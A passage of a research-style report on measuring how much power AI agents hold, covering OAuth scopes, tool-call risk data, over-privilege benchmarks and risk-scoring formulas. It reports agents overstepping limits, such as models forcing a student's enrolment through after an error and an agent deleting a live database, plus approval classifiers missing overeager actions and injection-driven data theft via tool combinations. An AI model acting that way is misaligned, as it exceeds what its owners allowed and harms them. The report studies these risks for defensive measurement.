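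NIST's guidance on agents is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST made agent security and identity part of a wider programme, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Booth and colleagues' concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens in September, and Booth (2026) continued NIST's series of posts on agent identity in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

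The NCCoE project is meant to produce a practical guide with working examples. It is still collecting comments to help define the work, according to its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the page's current term for AI). The first phase covers agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

### Why scopes are the best basis for weights, and why outsiders rarely see them

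Granted scopes would be a better basis for weighting integrations than tool descriptions or labels, because the outside system enforces the scopes. Dishonest labels, malicious emails and more capable models can't enlarge them. Scopes also distinguish between owners whose servers have identical public listings, such as one who grants `files:read` and another who grants `files:*`.

A scope measures only privilege, so an analyst has to judge consequence separately. Some credentials have no scopes, and for those the analyst should assume that C includes everything the account can do.

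Usually only the owner and the service that issued the token can check its scopes. A server's published list of scopes is a poor substitute, because it is supposed to show the minimum for basic use and doesn't record what any user approved. Direct testing is also limited. The OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues had to exclude included 316 behind companies' access controls, which may well hold the most valuable data. Even owners can be mistaken about what a token permits, as PocketOS was about its domain token.

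The services that issue credentials are in the best position to supply the missing data on what agents' credentials permit. GitHub's MCP server already reads the scopes of classic tokens, so GitHub could publish, without identifying any customer, the share of tokens used with the server that permit writing or administration. These figures would miss agents that use a person's own login, because a service may be unable to tell the agent from the person, as NIST points out.

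## How much of the permitted power do agents use?

Agents rarely use all the power their tools and credentials give them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one security vendor's finding that the people and programs with access to cloud systems used 1% of their permissions. In the paper's GitHub example, a classic access token with the broad `repo` scope lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs two of those tools, both read-only. If the user can open 50 repositories, the task uses 2 of the 2,000 available combinations of tool and repository, or 0.1%.

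Weighting an integration by what it permits could give very different results from weighting it by what agents do with it. Evidence about what agents do comes from records of real tool calls and from tests in which a model can choose between a weaker and a stronger tool.

### A million tool calls

The largest set of records here comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on Claude. Claude read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that nothing would follow if the call went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it is operating independently.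 Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores:

| Cluster of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
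| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Retrieving medical records scored twice as high for risk as trading cryptocurrency, even though it only reads data. The high score for records makes sense, because nobody can undo a leak. The low score for trades is harder to accept, since a bad trade can lose a lot of money at once. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades went through, and a low average could still include a few large trades among many small ones. Anthropic treats the scores as only a rough way to compare actions.

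Claude classified only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, as irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible call is sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% of calls seemed to involve a person in some way.

The 73% is an upper limit. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes counted a person who wasn't there, for example because the agent was moderating a user's message. Involvement was also lower for harder tasks, at 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones.

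Human approval may not be much of a check, either. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but with so few requests rejected, they probably didn't stop many mistakes. Automatic safeguards can be weak too. Tu and Tu report that Anthropic's classifier, which approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user, missed 17% of 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's own test and as many as 81% in an outside test.

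The sample covers a single provider, and Anthropic could examine each call only separately. Reading a private file and posting text on a public page may each look harmless, even when the agent is posting what it has just read. Several of the highest-risk clusters look like security tests, so some of the riskiest calls were probably simulated. If so, the real risk is lower than the scores imply. However, Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so its examples can't include a dangerous use that only one company has tried.

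Sampling by call also gives extra weight to long coding sessions. Suppose a coding agent edits files 240 times, while ten customer service agents each look up one order and send one email. Only the ten emails are irreversible, which is 3.8% of the 260 calls, but ten of the 11 agents took an irreversible action. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, so the share of agents that sometimes take irreversible actions could be far above 0.8%.

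### Why 0.8% is compatible with 65%

By early 2026, tools that can change something made up 65% of tool downloads in Stein's data. It may seem odd that so few of the calls in Anthropic's sample from around the same time were irreversible.

But downloads record installations, while Anthropic's figure counts calls, and an agent may never call a tool it has. Stein also counted public MCP servers, while Anthropic's customers can connect unpublished tools as well.

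Most changes are also easy to reverse. Stein's typical action tool makes a change like a file edit, which the owner can usually undo. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its calls changed something. If 65% did, the 0.8% of calls that were irreversible would make up about 1.2% of all changes.

The 0.8% also depends on how strictly Claude judged. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft grades, more than half of the tools that change something are classed as irreversible. More of Anthropic's calls would probably count as irreversible by that standard, though nobody has regraded them.

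### Does a model pick a stronger tool than it needs?

Usage records rarely show whether an agent could have done the same job with less power. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test for this. Each of its 544 scenarios gives a model a task and six simulated tools, three standard and three more powerful. Any of the six can complete the task. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked this for each scenario, so a model that picks a powerful tool shouldn't have needed it.

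In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The standard tools go through the student's adviser, the registrar or the course software. The powerful ones include a tool that forces the enrolment through and another that writes directly to the database.

Yang and colleagues define an over-privileged choice formally. Let x be the task and p(t) the privilege level of a tool t. Let Uᵢ(x) be the set of tools that could complete the task and that the agent hasn't ruled out by step i. Choosing tool t at step i is over-privileged if:

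there is a tool s in Uᵢ(x) with p(s) < p(t)

In other words, the agent uses a stronger tool while a weaker one that would do the job is still available.

Each model gets five turns. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a busy server, and a repeat call succeeds. The powerful tools work the first time. In the scoring, a standard tool stops counting as available once the agent has tried it.

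Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Failed calls made over-privileged choices much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but turned to one after trying a single standard tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. In the enrolment scenario, the small model Qwen3-4B started with the adviser's tool, which returned an error message with a request to try again. Instead of retrying, the model forced the enrolment through.

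Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other improved on both measures, though its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This is understandable because a request such as enrolling a student is legitimate, so a model has no reason to refuse it.

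Developers have released newer models since, and a different test can give very different rates. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models chose tools for requests about email, online shopping and files. GPT-5.5 made over-privileged choices for 47.9% of requests and Claude Opus 4.7 for 47.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the most restrained models on ToolPrivBench, did so for 56%.

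FORTIS involves no failed calls, but many of its requests are vague or make a broader tool more convenient. Its scoring is also stricter, because any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counts as over-privileged, even if it is no more powerful than the tools in it. An unnecessary lookup could therefore count. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same test but are poor estimates of how often agents overreach in ordinary work.

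Both tests also assume that someone can rank tools from weakest to strongest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, no single option is the least privileged. The figure for Google is 3.2%. For example, an agent might be able to arrange a meeting by reading either one person's entire mailbox or everyone's calendars. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is worse.

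### Telling the model how powerful each tool is

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They also tried adding a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10".

When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. When calls failed, the figures were 70.4% and 87.7%. So most of these two models' over-privileged choices were reactions to errors, and agents with reliable tools should make far fewer. Parkinson and colleagues didn't run this comparison on the five largest models.

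The privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices most for Qwen3.5-397B, whose rate fell by 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels that gave each tool's response time produced no such fall, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. Qwen3.5-397B's attempts to publish an article show how:

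| What the model received | What it did |
|---|---|
| No labels | Tried one standard tool, got an error and used a powerful tool |
| Labels | Tried all three standard tools, got three errors and used the same powerful tool |
| Labels and an instruction to use the least privilege necessary | Tried one standard tool, got an error and tried it again successfully |

The attempt with labels alone doesn't count as over-privileged, because the model had tried every standard tool once. Yet repeating any of those calls would have worked. The same loophole makes some models look more restrained than they are, as these results without labels show:

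| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5's over-privileged rate was less than half of Qwen3.5-397B's, but Kimi K2.5 used powerful tools in more scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used them, but it seldom finished the task. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, though an owner might reasonably want the agent to try again.

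Combining the labels with the instruction worked better than the labels alone. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of scenarios without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. The labels also kept most of their effect on the two Qwen models when Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. This suggests that carelessly written labels would still help, but also that a model would follow a dishonest label on a malicious server.

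### Should weights follow use or permission?

The case for weighting by use is that unused power harms no one. Two companies might give their agents identical GitHub tokens, but one agent only summarises issues while the other rewrites code all day. Weighting by permission would give them the same weight. It would also give a high weight to almost every agent with a blanket token, which wouldn't help a regulator find the agents that are making changes.

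An obvious objection is that a harmless average can hide one terrible action. But a measure of use doesn't have to be an average. Tu and Tu score each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions, such as changing data, reading secrets and making changes that persist. For each dimension, they take the highest level the agent reached during the task and subtract the level the task required:

excess = max(highest level reached − level required, 0)

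One needless deletion among a thousand lookups still counts in full. Attempts that the system blocked also count, so being stopped does not count in an agent's favor.

A harder problem for this approach is that records cover only the past. PocketOS created its token to manage web domains, so a record of the token's use would probably have looked harmless until an agent used it to delete the live database. Even a long clean record is weak evidence about rare actions. If an agent has made n calls without deleting a database, and each call has the same small, independent chance of deleting one, that chance could be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 10,000 clean calls the limit is 0.03%, or an average of three deletions in the next 10,000 calls.

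That calculation assumes the agent's behaviour stays the same, but an owner can change it by switching models. Tu and Tu trained a small model to use less authority and tested it on 500 new tasks. With the same tools and instructions, the share of runs in which it finished the task but used more authority than it needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. This was the best of three training runs, so the typical improvement may be smaller. Switching models can also make the behaviour worse. In FORTIS, Li and colleagues had models choose among published sets of instructions. GPT-5.4 failed on 52.7% of requests, mostly by choosing a more powerful set than necessary, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini failed on 45.5%.

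Agents' behaviour can also change without a new model. On ToolPrivBench, a temporary error was enough to change it. Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more with them than expected.

Permissions don't have this weakness. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential nobody gave it, however capable or evasive it becomes. Anthropic judges agents this way in its own security reviews. Its *Zero risk isn't the job* says reviewers ask what untrusted content an agent takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, and how far the damage could spread.

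Permissions are a better basis than use for measuring reach, because reach concerns what an agent could do, and an agent's behavior can change overnight. Use should be reported separately, because it better indicates the harm agents are likely to be causing now and helps owners decide which permissions to remove. If an agent hasn't written to a repository for six months, its owner can probably withdraw write access without disrupting any work.

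The gap between what an agent may do and what its task requires can also serve as a measure. *Ajar* (2026) describes a test of security systems that decide which tool calls to allow. The test measures the share of unnecessary calls that a system allows, with more harmful calls counting for more. It also measures the share of necessary calls allowed, because a system that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

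In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for this gap. An agent would start with few permissions and borrow others, using up part of a limited budget for each minute it held them. The GitHub agent could start with its two read-only tools, borrow write access to fix a bug, and return it afterwards to stop the charge. If it didn't return the access, the permission would expire anyway. The researchers have not yet tested whether agents would spend such a budget sensibly.

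## How can the different weights be combined into one measure?

One integration can have many grades, whether they come from annotations, stakes scores or granted scopes. To rank agents, an analyst has to combine the grades across all of each agent's tools. The choice of formula matters as much as the grades, because two reasonable formulas can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### Four ways to combine

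A weighted sum gives each tool *t* a weight w(t) and adds up the weights. A plain count is the special case where every weight is 1.

S = Σ w(t)

The maximum keeps only the largest weight:

M = max w(t)

A product multiplies factors that describe the whole agent, such as what it may change and how far the damage could spread:

P = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

A profile keeps a separate entry for each dimension:

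V = (v₁, v₂, …, vₖ)

Agent A has 40 read-only lookups. Agent B can read a mailbox, send email and transfer money. If a read has a weight of 1, and emails and transfers both count as irreversible, the scores are:

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 40 | 3 | A |
| Sum, irreversible action = 10 | 40 | 21 | A |
| Sum, irreversible action = 100 | 40 | 201 | B |
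| Maximum, irreversible action = 10 | 1 | 10 | B |
| Maximum, irreversible action = 100 | 1 | 100 | B |

The ranking of A and B reverses when an irreversible action counts as much as 19.5 lookups, since 1 + 2 × 19.5 = 40. An analyst can't determine from the nature of emails or bank transfers whether one of them should count as 19 lookups or 20, yet that choice decides which agent looks more dangerous. A larger weight doesn't solve the problem, because A would still overtake B with enough lookups. With a weight of 100, it would need 202.

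The maximum avoids this, and it also doesn't depend on how developers package tools. If B's developer offered the same email function under two names, B's sum would rise from 21 to 31 while its maximum stayed at 10. But most improvements don't change the maximum. If B's owner removed the transfer tool, the maximum would still be 10, because sending email has the same weight.

An average would be worse than either. B's average weight is 7 when an irreversible action counts as 10. If its owner added A's 40 lookups, the average would fall to 1.4, even though B could still do everything it could before.

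Multiplying the weights has a different weakness. Suppose an analyst scores write access from 0 to 3 and possible harm from 1 to 3, then multiplies the two. An agent that can read all of a hospital's patient files but can't edit them scores zero, however much harm a leak would do.

### Why grades don't add up

A more basic problem with sums than the choice between 10 and 100 is that most of the grades in use are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. In Waghmare and Sufi's five grades of reversibility, an irreversible action is worse than a compensable one, but the scale doesn't measure how much worse, so any set of rising numbers represents the grades equally well.

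Take one agent with two compensable tools and another with a single irreversible tool:

| Numbers given to the five grades | Two compensable tools | One irreversible tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 | 4 | 10 |

The two agents' sums are equal in the first row, and each agent has the higher sum in one of the other two. The maximum ranks the agent with the irreversible tool higher in all three rows because it uses only the order of the grades.

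Adding works for quantities with real units, such as dollars or hours of lost work, as long as the analyst avoids counting the same loss twice. Two tools that can each spend the same $500 balance put $500 at risk in total, not $1,000. A similar error occurs when dimensions overlap. For example, a bank transfer might be given 10 points on each of three dimensions for what may be a single danger.

### The attack surface metric

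Software security researchers faced the same problem before agents existed. A program's attack surface is the set of routes by which an attacker could get into it or get data out of it. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, divided these routes into methods (functions that an outsider can call), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files that the program reads). Each route gets a ratio:

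r = damage potential / effort

The metric adds up the ratios within each group and reports three totals:

attack surface = (Σ r over methods, Σ r over channels, Σ r over data)

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort of attacking it depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Dividing damage potential by effort gives a single score. If an analyst assigns 5 to administrator privileges and 1 to open access, a method that runs with administrator privileges scores 5 / 1 = 5 when anyone can call it and 5 / 5 = 1 when only an administrator can.

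Dividing by effort is worth borrowing because a weight based on privilege alone leaves out differences in exposure. B's transfer tool is more exposed if B reads mail from strangers than if it reads only messages from its owner, although the tool and the credential are the same in both cases.

The values of 5 and 1 are still a matter of judgement, so the sums have the same problem as ordinal grades. Keeping three totals at least avoids deciding how many files equal one network connection, but the metric may not rank two programs if one has the larger total for methods and the other for data.

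Manadhata and Wing tested their choices by surveying system administrators and analysing Microsoft's security bulletins. They also checked whether patches for known flaws tended to lower a program's score. These are sensible tests of whether the metric reflects what specialists mean by exposure, but they don't show that programs with higher scores suffer more attacks.

Field data suggest that the link to real attacks is loose. Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, argue that counts of flaws and attack surfaces don't give a full picture, partly because attackers never use some flaws. In a summary of the same research, Dumitraș (2014), in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*, defines an "exploitation ratio":

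exploitation ratio = flaws used in real attacks / flaws publicly disclosed

Overall, about 15% of the known flaws in the study had a recorded attack, and the share did not exceed 35% for any product. So most known flaws added to a product's apparent exposure without any recorded attack. Dumitraș proposes instead measuring the "exercised" attack surface, the number of distinct flaws that attackers exploit on a given machine in a given month.

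This doesn't make the attack surface irrelevant. The exploitation ratio fell notably after the release of Internet Explorer 7, which removed support for several older technologies to reduce the attack surface. But that release also introduced a sandbox, and Dumitraș warns that the effects of several protections in one product are hard to separate. The 15% is also a poor guide to the present, since attackers can now use AI to turn a published flaw into a working attack.

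### Risk scores for phone apps

Android apps offer a closer parallel to agents, because each app declares the permissions it wants. In 2012, Peng, Gates and colleagues proposed a way to turn these lists into scores in *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*. An app's score depends on how unusual its set of permissions is:

score = −ln P(the app's permissions)

The simplest version treats permissions as independent, so the score is a sum in which rarer permissions add more. A permission that half of all apps request adds 0.7, while one that 1% of apps request adds 4.6. The weights come from data, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

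The researchers also require any measure of reach to give an app a lower score when it loses a permission. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this requirement, but an average doesn't.

They tested the scores by checking whether known malicious apps ranked above ordinary ones from Google's store. The scores separated the two groups better than earlier methods, and the simple version performed well. This is a stronger test than asking experts, because it checks the scores against apps that turned out to be harmful. But a malicious app that requests only common permissions would still get a low score.

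That failure would be serious for agents. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in Stein's data. If an analyst used those shares as the probabilities, an action tool's weight would fall by two-thirds, from 1.3 to 0.4, even if the tool could do exactly what it did before. Rarity helps to find malicious apps because they differ from most apps, but it doesn't measure how much damage a tool permits, and the most popular agent tools are among the most powerful.

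### Current schemes for agents

OpenAI's guide gives no formula for turning its criteria into a low, medium or high rating, so two developers could rate the same tool differently. This makes the ratings a poor basis for comparing companies, though they are good enough for deciding when an agent should pause for a check. Using only three levels also avoids implying more precision than a judgement can support.

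Singapore's framework for agentic AI also lists factors without a formula for combining them. It separates severity from likelihood, which is a sound structure for a risk assessment, but an organisation still has to decide how much each factor counts.

**The Cloud Security Alliance's product.** The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, does offer a formula. Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four factors:

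risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system, and impact is the most harm that one failure could plausibly do. The document describes a five-point scale for each factor, but its scoring table runs only from 1 to 3. Possible scores range from 1 to 81 on the table's scale and would range from 1 to 625 on a five-point scale.

The arithmetic in its main example is also wrong. An agent that can change access rules in a live system gets 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the printed total is 48. Four factors from 1 to 3 can't multiply to 48, although several combinations on a five-point scale can, so the figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

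Better proofreading wouldn't solve every problem. The definition of impact already includes the permissions and autonomy that the owner has granted, so both count twice. Multiplication can also hide severe danger. Suppose a hospital's records assistant can only read, acts only with approval and isn't essential to the hospital, but could expose every patient's file. It might score 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. Agent A, which looks up trains and weather without asking anyone, might also score 3 (1 × 3 × 1 × 1).

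The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't say which combined scores fall into its low, medium and high tiers, and it doesn't report testing the formula against incidents or expert rankings. Its best advice is to keep the four separate scores, because systems with the same combined score can have very different risks.

**OWASP's uplift.** OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has the most elaborate scheme. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 2026. The scheme starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds an "uplift" for the agent's characteristics:

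uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × threat

final score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation

F is the sum of ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. Mitigation ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

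OWASP works through ten scenarios, all with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and weak safeguards. Four of them show how the formula behaves:

| Scenario | CVSS | F | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses an agent to infect a company's internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| A message causes failures in a chain of agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| False data lead an agent to shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
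| An attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The arithmetic in all ten is correct. For the inaccurate assistant, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score from 2.1 ("low") to 7.1 ("high"). If the attack were only theoretical, the score would be 4.7 ("medium").

That assistant has no relevant access to outside tools, so its tools factor is 0. Raising the factor to 1, for broad access to cloud systems or databases, would add only 0.8 points. The tools factor can never add a full point to a score because it is one of ten equal parts of the uplift. Broader access can also raise the CVSS score, which covers damage to connected systems, but the direct effect is small given how much tool access matters to what an agent can do.

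The uplift also narrows the range of scores. The ten CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, while the final scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are "critical". Only one pair of flaws clearly changes places in OWASP's examples, although OWASP says the uplift can substantially reorder flaws. Both flaws in that pair end up in the critical band, where OWASP advises treating differences in score as meaningless.

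Strong safeguards have the opposite effect. They multiply the score by 0.67, so the highest possible result is 6.7, which is "medium". With strong safeguards, the water agent would score 6.1, below the CVSS score of 6.9 that OWASP describes as a floor. An agent that can cut off a city's water would then rank as less urgent than an assistant that gives wrong answers.

OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal and tells people not to average them, but its formula adds and multiplies ordinal grades. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. It is also developing a decision tree, in which the answers to a series of questions lead to a recommended response. A decision tree suits ordinal grades better because it doesn't depend on the distance between them.

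A NIST study examined whether the equation behind CVSS version 3 reflected the expert opinion of the people who maintain it. A similar study of OWASP's formula would show whether specialists agree with its rankings. To find out whether higher scores go with more harm, researchers would also need incident records and scores for agents that had no incidents.

Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* describes plans to extend a rating system from AI models to MCP servers, with a separate confidence score. Reporting confidence is useful when so many inputs are guesses, but rating each server individually would not account for what happens when a user connects several.

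### Dangerous combinations

In a weighted sum, a new tool adds the same amount whatever else the agent has. This is badly wrong for what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker who plants instructions needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

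B has all three ingredients in two tools, since its mailbox reader supplies the first two and its email tool the third. With weights of 1 and 10, removing the mailbox reader takes away two ingredients but lowers B's sum only from 21 to 20. Removing the transfer tool lowers the sum to 11 but leaves the route for stealing data open. An owner trying to lower the score as fast as possible would therefore leave B's private mail exposed.

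Adding up the weights can miss a risk that comes from combining tools, even if every tool is read-only. Suppose agent A has 40 lookup tools, each with a weight of 1. One returns text from the open web, and another sends search terms to a service that an attacker controls. Adding a lookup for train times would raise the sum to 41 without changing the risk. Adding one that opens the user's private files would also raise the sum to 41, but the attacker could then use instructions planted on a web page to make the agent send the files' contents out as search terms.

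Stein notes that some actions are harmful only in combination, but grades tools individually. Stein ranks tools by how much they expand what an agent can do, with general-purpose action tools highest, narrow action tools next, and all other tools lowest. Web search is in the lowest group, although it is a common source of untrusted content.

The Model Context Protocol blog concludes that this kind of risk is a property of the session, meaning everything an agent has available while it works on a request. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and no server's author can know what the others will be. The risk of a tool that searches email therefore depends on what else is in the session. The blog adds that MCP isn't the only source of the danger, since a tool built into the application can complete a dangerous combination.

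### Scoring sets of tools

A defender of measurement can reply that nothing forces an analyst to score tools one at a time. A formula can take the whole set of tools T and add a penalty when all three ingredients are present:

v(T) = Σ w(t) + k × p(T) × u(T) × o(T)

Here p(T) is 1 if any tool in the set reads private data and 0 otherwise. Likewise, u(T) indicates untrusted content and o(T) an outward channel. If k is 100, B scores 121. Removing the mailbox reader, which is the right change, now lowers the score to 20.

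The reply is correct, and phone security has a precedent. In 2009, Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel built Kirin, a program that checked Android apps against rules for suspicious combinations of permissions. One rule covered apps that could monitor phone calls, record sound and use the internet. Kirin flagged ten of 311 popular apps. Five had dangerous functions, while the other five had reasonable uses for the permissions. Rules like these are good for finding cases for a person to examine, but they can't distinguish a harmful purpose from a legitimate one.

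Checking every combination of tools isn't practical. If one user connected all of A's and B's tools in a single session, the 43 tools would form about 8.8 trillion sets. Checking three yes-or-no labels on each tool takes just 129 entries, but it finds only combinations that someone has thought of. It would miss the pair of AWS permissions that let an agent relabel an administrator and then create a key for that account.

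The session can also be too small a unit. If an agent saves notes from an untrusted web page and reads them the next day, the attacker's text has crossed into a new session. The analyst then has to include the agent's memory and any other agents that share it.

Controls can also depend on what has already happened in a session. One proposal quoted on the Model Context Protocol blog would mark a session as "tainted" once the agent has read untrusted content, then block any action that could send data out unless a person approves it. This is less disruptive than forbidding the combination, but a measure of reach should still count all three ingredients from the start.

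### Ranking without a total

The penalty k is as arbitrary as any other weight. A profile can record the combination without choosing a value for it. If B's credential limits payments to $200 a day, the two agents look like this:

| Entry | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest action to undo | No effect | Irreversible |
| Most it can pay out in a day | $0 | $200 |
| Private data it can read | None | A mailbox |
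| Direct means of causing injury | None | None |
| All three ingredients for data theft | No | Yes |

B is at least as high as A in every row and higher in four of them, so it ranks above A whatever positive weight each row gets. Decision theorists call this dominance. It uses only the order within each row, so it suits ordinal grades. Adding more harmless lookups to A can't reverse the ranking.

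The profile can't rank many pairs of agents. For example, an agent that can read 5,000 patients' records ranks higher in one row, while one that can pay out $5,000 ranks higher in another. This is a drawback for a regulator who has to decide which company to inspect first. Without published weights, the regulator will still make that choice, but privately.

In such cases an analyst can publish a total for that decision, along with the weights and the full profile, then recalculate it over the range of weights that reasonable people might choose. If the order of the agents stays the same, the exact weights don't affect the ranking. If the order changes, as it does for A and B between 10 and 100, the analyst should report the two agents as unranked.
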